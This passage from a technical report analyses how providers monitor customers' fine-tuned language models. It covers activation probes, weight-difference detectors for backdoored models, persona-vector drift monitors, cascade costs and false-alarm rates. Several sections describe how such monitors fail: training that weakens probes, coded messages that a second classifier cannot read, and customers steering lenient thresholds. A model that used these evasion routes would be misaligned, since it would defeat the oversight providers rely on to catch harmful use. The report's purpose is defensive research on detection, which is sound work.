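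Wehner and Fritz also think that fine-tuning lowered all of the probe's scores but mostly kept their order. If so, AUROC understates how much detection drops at a fixed threshold. Suppose harmful and harmless scores are both normally distributed, with the harmful average three standard deviations higher, and the provider's threshold flags 1% of harmless cases. The probe then catches about 75% of harmful cases. If training lowers every score by one standard deviation, it catches only 37%. If the provider uses harmless prompts to reset the threshold so that it flags 1% of them, the probe catches about 75% again.

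The evidence is thin, because each result comes from a single run and Wehner and Fritz describe the measurements as noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three responses. The experiment was a hard test of the probe in one respect, because the training had direct access to it, which a customer would not have. But Wehner and Fritz were trying to make the model less toxic, and they did not search for the training that would damage the probe most.

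Toxicity is also visible in the text, so an ordinary classifier could label the new model's responses to train the fresh probes. But a provider that doesn't know a customer's code can't label examples written in it. Retraining the probes on plain English might then still leave them weak on coded requests.

A different probe design could help. Wehner and Fritz cite concurrent work by Gupta and Jenner, who found that attention probes and probes based on the highest score resisted this kind of training better than standard linear probes. But relying on the highest score caused many false alarms in Google DeepMind's tests on long prompts.

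### Looking for whatever the training changed

A provider can also look for signs of the customer's training itself, without deciding in advance what harm looks like. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start by subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

For a LoRA adapter, this difference is simply BA, which the provider already has. Zhong and Raghunathan then split the difference into parts with a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

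ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part works like a small rule. The more a layer's input points along vᵢ, the more the rule adds along uᵢ to the output, and the number σᵢ sets the rule's strength. The parts run from strongest to weakest, so the first few u's are the main directions in which training changed the layer's output. Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 from each of two matrices in every layer, the ones that produce the attention and MLP outputs. (An adapter whose thin side is 4 wide has at most four per matrix.)

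While the model is in use, the monitor measures how closely each token's activations a point along each direction u:

similarity = a·u / (‖a‖ ‖u‖)

The monitor measures the cosine similarity between each token's activations and a vector u. It records the lowest and highest values in normal traffic and flags a text if any token falls outside that range. Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) and the normal range is −0.3 to 0.4. A token with activations (2, −1) has a similarity of 0.18 and passes, but one with activations (1, 2) has a similarity of 0.98, so the monitor flags the text.

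The main tests used models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Everyday conversations from two public collections set the normal range.

| Fine-tuning method | Kind of backdoor | Flagged before the response | Flagged by the end of the response | False positives on everyday conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Four kinds | 97–100% | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
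| LoRA | Multiple triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| All weights | Two kinds | 100% | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| All weights | Multiple triggers | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | One kind | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93% to 100% detection, which leaves out the weak LoRA result. They attribute that result to overlap between the triggers and the everyday conversations, and detection was much better in a repeat with other triggers.

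They also tried a simpler monitor that measures only how far the activations have moved from the base model's. On the five models trained with reinforcement learning, it detected between 11.5% and 97.4% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 2%. The weight-based monitor detected at least 98.7% on each of them with a false-positive rate below 2%, so the direction of a change is evidently more informative than its size.

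Detection was less reliable when training had changed something broader than the model's response to a trigger. On three models trained to forget a subject, such as dangerous biology, the monitor flagged between 36% and 95% of exchanges about that subject, and its false-positive rates were at most 1.8%.

None of these models had learned a code. A coded request would make a model use what it had learned, so it could well produce unusual activity along the main directions. But the monitor would also react to harmless uses of the new behaviour, such as ordinary questions about claims to the insurer's chatbot. If the normal range is based on general conversations, much of the insurer's traffic may look abnormal. Basing it on each customer's own traffic would let the insurer's questions pass, but also a code that another customer uses all day. A backdoor is easier to detect because its trigger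 is rare.

The monitor also needs a lot of text to establish what is normal. After n harmless texts, the next one has about a 1 in n chance of setting a new high along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1% only after 256,000 texts. The real rate can be much lower, because one unusual text may fall outside many ranges at once. The provider would have to set the ranges separately for each adapter, although it could use stored conversations if a model had little traffic.

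### Reading a model's training from its activations

Activations can also reveal the purpose of a customer's training before anyone uses the model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a base model and its fine-tuned version. They computed the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens and averaged the results. They then translated the average difference into words, using methods such as the logit lens. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Adding the difference to the model's activations made it write text that resembled its training data.

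An AI agent based on GPT-5 received these results for 33 fine-tuned models and was asked to identify what each had learned. It could also send five prompts to each model and its base version. Another model graded the answers and found that the agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no activation results. For the details, the agent with the activation results got a high grade on only 30% of the models, and the agent without them on 1%.

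A provider already has the customer's training file, but the file may not show what the model learned from it. One of the 33 models learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. A screener reading those numbers would have had no reason to suspect the preference, but the agent discovered it from the activation differences alone.

The traces were weaker after more varied training on a specialist field, and faint or absent after the kind of broad training that produces a chat model. Finding no traces therefore doesn't prove that the training was harmless. None of the 33 models had learned a cipher, so it is also unclear whether the method would reveal one or only the subject of the customer's cover story.

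### Persona vectors and shifts in character

Some of the changes a provider wants to catch are accidental. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattery or a willingness to cause harm. Researchers find this direction by comparing responses that show the trait with responses that don't, then track how far a model moves along it during fine-tuning (Kaplan, 2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software needs only a plain-language description of the trait to extract the vector.

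Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a related monitor from seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and sycophancy. For each trait, they ran 150 prompts with instructions that expressed it and 150 with instructions that contradicted it through the base model. The difference between the average activations, scaled to length 1, gave the direction d. They then measured each fine-tuned model's shift on 115 neutral prompts:

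shift = (average h after training − average h before) · d

If d = (0.8, −0.6) and the average activations move from (1, 2) to (2, 1), they change by (1, −1), so the shift along d is 0.8 × 1 + (−0.6) × (−1) = 1.4. A statistical model used all seven shifts to predict how often the fine-tuned model would give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and raised an alarm when the predicted rate was above 6%.

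Nghiem and colleagues tested this on 468 snapshots from 36 training runs, using three datasets that the monitor had not been fitted to. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous snapshots, about 4 of 217, and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones, about 5 of 251. In 20 of the 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm by the time the misbehaviour appeared. But harmless training can also shift a model's activations a long way. On Llama and Gemma, training on maths problems shifted them in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though less far. Nghiem and colleagues warn that the monitor may need recalibration for a new model or a different training method.

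Kaplan's experiment with their code shows why a provider might want such a measurement alongside a release test. He fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied the share of it that was subtly harmful. The internal readings rose steadily with that share, but the model's answers hardly changed until it reached 90%, because the reasoning before each answer hid the shift. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the share increased. A release test with reasoning on could therefore have passed a model that misbehaved as soon as the insurer turned reasoning off to save money.

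These methods measure the whole model rather than individual requests, so they can't block a response. They could also miss a model that behaves well in plain English and misbehaves only in code, because the neutral prompts might not bring out the change.

### Secrecy, refitting and comparison with the base model

A frozen probe depends most on secrecy. Customers can't train directly against a probe whose weights they don't know, but one probe may monitor every customer's model for months, and each blocked request reveals a little about it. Secrecy also protects less when the base model's weights are public. Wehner and Fritz come closest to testing secrecy with their held-out probes, which did no better overall than the probes the model had trained against. But the original probes lost so little accuracy that secrecy could not have helped much.

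Refitting the probe can work even if the customer knows the old one, because the new probe can use a different direction. Wehner and Fritz trained ten probes on different samples of toxic text, and the average similarity between their weights was only 0.25, on a scale where identical directions score 1. But the provider needs labelled examples to refit a probe, and for an unknown code it has none unless it can find some in the training file.

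The weight-difference monitor, the activation differences and the trait measurements all depend on comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model. The customer can't alter the base model, and the provider doesn't need examples of the customer's code. These methods would still be somewhat useful if customers knew how they worked, although a customer might find a way to train the model that leaves fainter traces. Teaching a model a code always changes its weights, so the provider will have a difference to examine. But honest customers change the weights too, so the provider would still need the training file, the traffic or the customer's explanation to find out what the change is for.

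## What does monitoring many customers' models cost, and how many false alarms does it raise?

A monitor uses computing time on every request, and each alarm it raises takes someone's time or leaves a user without an answer. The alarms are usually harder to limit than the computing time, because nearly all traffic is harmless and the false-positive rate applies to all of it.

### Most alarms are false when harm is rare

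Suppose a provider's fine-tuned models receive 10 million requests in a month, and 100 of them are harmful. One monitor checks every request, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. A slower, more accurate monitor then checks whatever the first one flags, and keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| The provider receives | 100 | 9,999,900 |
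| The first monitor flags | 90 | 99,999 |
| The second monitor also flags | about 86 | about 1,000 |

Only about one in 1,100 of the first monitor's alarms is genuine. Reviewing a month's alarms at five minutes each would take more than 8,300 hours. The second monitor cuts this to about 90 hours, which a small team could handle, and one in 13 of the remaining alarms is genuine. If the provider blocked these requests automatically instead of reviewing them, it would refuse about 12 harmless requests for every harmful one.

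To find the FPR that blocking requires, let P be the share of blocked requests that should be harmful. Then

FPR = TPR × (harmful requests / harmless requests) × (1 − P) / P

With a TPR of 90%, the FPR has to be about 9 in a million for half the blocked requests to be harmful, and about 1 in a million for nine in ten to be harmful. The two monitors in the example have a combined FPR of 1 in 10,000.

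A provider may reasonably block at a higher FPR than this if the danger is great enough. Refusing a harmless question about pathogens wastes someone's time, while an answer that helps a person make a weapon could kill people. Twelve wrong refusals may therefore be acceptable to stop one such answer, though they would be hard to justify to stop an insult. For severe dangers, the practical limit is how many refusals customers will tolerate in total.

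### A cheap monitor for everything, a costly one for the rest

This arrangement of two monitors is called a cascade. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate its cost as

total cost = cost of first monitor + f × cost of second monitor

where f is the share of harmless traffic that goes on to the second monitor. If the first costs 0.1% as much as running the main model, the second costs as much as the model itself, and f is 5%, the total is 5.1%. In their tests on prompts about biological weapons, a cascade that started with a probe cost less than a tenth as much as using the large classifier on everything, with little loss of accuracy. The costs are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the sizes of its models confidential.

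A probe makes a good first monitor because it reads activations the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter model used as a text classifier needs about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

Anthropic's first published classifiers were expensive by comparison. Sharma and colleagues reported that they added 23% to the computing cost and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited their use. The later paper rebuilt that design with newer components and compared three alternatives with it:

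| System | Computing cost, relative to the rebuilt design | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Request and response classifiers, rebuilt | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The rebuilt design is a different system that refused far fewer queries than the original, so multiplying 23% by 3.5% would not give the final system's overhead.

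In the cascade of two text classifiers, the small classifier processed all traffic, passed on about 10% of it, and accounted for about 77% of the cost. Replacing it with a probe removed nearly all of that cost, and the probe passed on only 5.5% of traffic. Some of the overall saving came not from the cascade but from newer models and more efficient software, which had already cut the cost of running the second classifier to about a third of that of the earlier exchange classifier.

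The 0.05% rate comes from a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. At these rates, in a month of 10 million requests, the second classifier would check 550,000 requests and the system would refuse 5,000. If only 100 of the 10 million requests were harmful, at least 4,900 of the refusals would be mistakes. Anthropic still considers the system fit for production. For dangers as severe as weapons, an FPR of a few in 10,000 therefore seems low enough for a monitor that blocks responses, while a monitor that only passes requests to another monitor can flag several per cent of them.

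Google DeepMind's cascade for cyberattack requests clears requests with a low probe score, flags those with a high score, and sends the rest to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. At another setting, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

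The team chose its thresholds to protect ordinary users from false alarms. It weighted a false alarm on an everyday prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless question about computer security. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on requests to Gemini.

A third design falls between a probe and a separate classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a copy of the model to recognise harmful prompts. This design did about as well as a separate classifier that used 25% as much compute as the main model, while its own compute was 4.25% of the main model's in an illustrative estimate. On a customer's model, the retrained layer could become outdated, just as a probe can.

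A cascade can also give an attacker an easier target, because a request that the first monitor clears never reaches the second. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did not test their cascades against people trying to exploit this weakness. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past Anthropic's later system and found one high-risk vulnerability. But Anthropic and Google tested these systems on their own models, whose training they control.

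### When the second monitor can't read the text

On ordinary text, the second monitor removes most of the probe's false alarms. On encoded text, it might remove the true ones. Anthropic's final system combines the two scores for each exchange that the probe passes on:

z = 0.55 × z from the probe + 0.45 × z from the classifier

Suppose a customer's model has learned a code that hides its messages in ordinary sentences. The probe gives a harmful request a score of 3, but the classifier does not decode the sentences and gives them −4. With weights of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, the combined score is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15, so a system that blocks above 0 lets the request through.

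Google's upper threshold avoids this, because a high enough probe score is sufficient on its own. But the probe alone then has to meet the strict FPR required for blocking, and the evidence on encoded text does not include an FPR measurement. An FPR of 1% would again mean about 100,000 false alarms a month.

For encoded text, the provider could use the customer's own model as the second monitor, but only on flagged requests. It could also run those requests through the base model, without the adapter, and apply the same probe. In experiments by He and colleagues, probes did little better than chance on encoded requests until the model had learned the code. A high score with the adapter and a low one without it would therefore suggest that the adapter lets the model understand the code. At Anthropic's flagging rate, the extra pass would cover 5.5% of requests. The provider would need to test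 the comparison on harmless codes first, because an adapter can also raise the score for reasons unrelated to harm.

### A thousand probes on one server

A provider with a thousand adapters may want a thousand versions of its probe. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, measured what this many probes cost when they run inside vLLM, a program for serving language models. They used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on one graphics processor and applied all 1,000 probes to every request. The table compares the results with the same server running no probes. The last column shows how much of the server's working memory for requests in progress was still available:

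| Type of probe | Memory for 1,000 probes | Throughput kept | Working memory kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one layer, last token | 6.8 MiB | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| Linear, all 42 layers, last token | 287 MiB | 95.2% | 99.4% |
| Linear, all layers, average over the prompt | 287 MiB | 95.8% | 99.3% |
| The same, but saving activations to score later | 287 MiB | 85.1% | 76.5% |
| Small neural network, all layers, average over the prompt | 4,594 MiB | 81.3% | 68.5% |
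| *GATEWATCH* rules, all layers and tokens | 27 MiB | 97.1% | 99.8% |

The timing of the calculation makes a large difference to linear probes that use every layer. Such a probe's score is a sum with one part per layer:

z = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + w₄₂·h₄₂ + b

The server can add each layer's part as soon as the model finishes that layer, then discard the activations. To average over a prompt, it keeps one running total per probe, which takes 3.9 KiB per request for all 1,000 probes. Saving the activations instead takes 588 KiB per request, which leaves less memory for other requests.

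Each customer needs only one of the thousand probes. A provider could compute all the scores and keep only that customer's, with about the overhead shown in the table. Looking up the right probe for each request would take less arithmetic but would add work to a system that already has to match each request with its adapter. Spanioli and David ran no adapters, so their results don't include the work of matching them to requests or any conflict between that and probe lookup.

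The measurements cover only computing overhead. Many of the 1,000 probes had random weights or were artificial copies, so they can be used to time a server but not to assess detection. Extra delay could also matter to users. With eight requests arriving per second, the time per token in the slowest 1% of cases rose by 0.6% for one-layer linear probes and by 8.4% for those that averaged over the prompt at all layers.

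The *GATEWATCH* rules in the last row combine a few features from sparse autoencoders with logical operations such as AND and OR. On 24 general classification tasks, rules with up to five operations averaged 80.5% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the best ordinary probes. A readable rule could help a provider explain a false alarm to a customer. But the features come from a dictionary trained on the base model, and fine-tuning may change when they activate.

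Storing a correction for each adapter can take far more memory than storing a probe. A linear probe on one layer of this model has 3,584 weights, or 7 KiB at two bytes each. A full realignment matrix for the same layer has 3,584 × 3,584 entries, so a thousand of them would fill about 24 GiB. If the provider folds each matrix into the probe's weights in advance, it needs to store only the thousand adjusted probes, which take 6.8 MiB. A new threshold adds one number per customer.

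### Checking the probe after every training job

After each training job, the provider has to check the probe on the new model. Running 1,000 harmless prompts through each of 1,000 models takes a million prompts in total, which is small compared with 10 million requests a month. The 1,000 prompts per model are enough to set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate, since about ten of them should score above it.

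Showing that a probe is safe to use for blocking takes a very large number of harmless prompts. If a probe flags none of n harmless prompts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 prompts without a false alarm, that limit is 0.3%, or six times Anthropic's refusal rate. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 prompts without a false alarm. Testing a thousand adapters this way would take 300 million prompts, or 30 times the month's traffic.

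The provider can avoid most of this by using each customer's probe only to decide what to send to a second monitor, such as a text classifier shared across customers. The classifier doesn't change when a customer trains a model, so the provider can measure its FPR once on a very large sample. This again works only for text the classifier can read. For encoded text, the provider has to choose between relying on a probe whose FPR it knows only roughly and adding a second check that also depends on the customer's model.

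Retraining the probe takes more computation than resetting its threshold, and how much more depends on the training set. For a thousand adapters, retraining with Google DeepMind's 3,175 examples would require running about 3.2 million prompts, while Anthropic's earlier set of 70,000 would require 70 million. Kramár and colleagues also trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the best. This usually improved results only slightly, far less than choosing a better design did, so a provider could skip most of the repeats when refitting a proven design for each customer.

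A provider can reasonably use traffic to decide how much to check each model. In the production data from Jaiswal and colleagues, five adapters received most of the requests for one base model. A provider could set precise thresholds for heavily used models like those and send a larger share of the little-used models' requests to the second monitor. The extra checks take little compute when a model answers only a few hundred requests.

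### Why specialists get more false alarms

Some customers get more false alarms than others. At the threshold Kramár and colleagues chose, their selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security, such as requests to review code for weaknesses, and 11.5% of harmless security conversations of several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1% of the security questions and 19.7% of the security conversations, so a language model used as the second monitor may have the same problem.

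Suppose 100 customers send 100,000 requests each, and two of them are security firms. At the false-alarm rates for short prompts, each firm gets about 6,700 false alarms and every other customer gets 700. The average rate is 0.82%, close to the other customers' 0.7%, even though the two firms get 16% of the false alarms. The team chose difficult security questions, so a real firm would probably get somewhat fewer false alarms.

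He and colleagues found a similar gap in chemistry. Their chemical-weapons probe on Llama had a log-space AUROC of 87.6% when the harmless examples were random chats, but 68.0% when they were chats about chemistry. The gap was also large on Qwen (86.8% versus 69.9%) and Gemma (89.1% versus 76.8%).

Requiring evidence from many tokens reduces false alarms from an isolated alarming word, but specialists use such words throughout a conversation. He et al. found that performance still falls in professional dialogue full of technical terms, because a long technical discussion can produce the same steady pattern in the activations as harmful planning. Most of the probes they tried also flagged people asking for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. Longer conversations make this worse, since a monitor that scores a response as the model writes it has to do so without the rest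 of the discussion.

If a laboratory fine-tunes a model on its own protocols, the subject matter, the laboratory's private notation and the changes that fine-tuning makes to the activations could each cause false alarms.

### What a separate threshold gains and risks

Setting a separate threshold for each customer would even out false alarm rates, but it would catch fewer harmful requests from customers whose harmless requests score high. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests both follow a bell curve, with harmful scores four standard deviations higher on average. A threshold with a 0.1% FPR on ordinary traffic then catches 82% of harmful requests. If a laboratory's harmless requests score one standard deviation above everyone else's, 1.8% of them trigger an alarm. Raising the laboratory's threshold to bring its FPR back to 0.1% lowers its TPR to 46%.

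The provider's monitoring would then be weakest where harmful requests are most likely to look like normal work. An employee or visitor at an honest laboratory may also have harmful aims, and a malicious customer could claim a specialty to get a more lenient threshold. If the provider sets thresholds automatically from recent traffic, customers can influence those thresholds through the requests they send.

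It would be safer to leave the probe's threshold alone and let more of the laboratory's requests go to the second monitor. The extra checks use computing time but don't cause any refusals. The provider could also add harmless text from the laboratory's field to the probe's training data, so that the probe learns to separate the two groups better.

### Stopping an answer, reviewing it or suspending the model

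Stopping an answer is the only response to an alarm that acts before the harm occurs, and stopping one by mistake does little damage. If an insurer's chatbot wrongly refuses a policyholder's question, the policyholder can rephrase it or telephone. Stopping answers automatically makes sense when the danger is severe and the false positive rate is a few in 10,000.

With a fine-tuned model, the provider could also take a milder step and answer a flagged request with the base model, without the adapter. The policyholder would get a more generic reply, and someone using a code the model had learned only through fine-tuning would probably get nothing useful. The provider would first have to make sure that the base model didn't give wrong answers about customers' products.

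Human review can work with a higher false positive rate, but it takes time and is possible only if the provider has kept the text, which some contracts forbid. If the text is encoded, the reviewer may also have to examine the training file or ask the insurer before deciding whether an alarm is real. Review is therefore more useful for finding a pattern across many alarms than for judging a single one.

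Suspending a customer's model cuts off all its users, including those who did nothing wrong, so one alarm is never enough to justify it. The number of alarms per model is better evidence. With a false positive rate of 1%, a model that receives 1,000 harmless requests should produce about ten alarms. If 200 of the requests were harmful and the true positive rate was 90%, it would produce about 188, which 1,000 harmless requests would almost never produce by chance.

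A high count can still have an innocent cause. In some of Shire and Kim's fine-tuning runs, the false-positive rate was off target by a factor of 5 to 14, and an increase of that size would turn ten false alarms into 50 to 140. A chemistry company might produce just as many in its ordinary work. Before suspending a model, the provider should recheck the threshold on that model, compare the count with those of similar customers, and ask the customer for an explanation. Meanwhile, it can keep blocking individual answers, which limits the danger without shutting down an honest customer's business.
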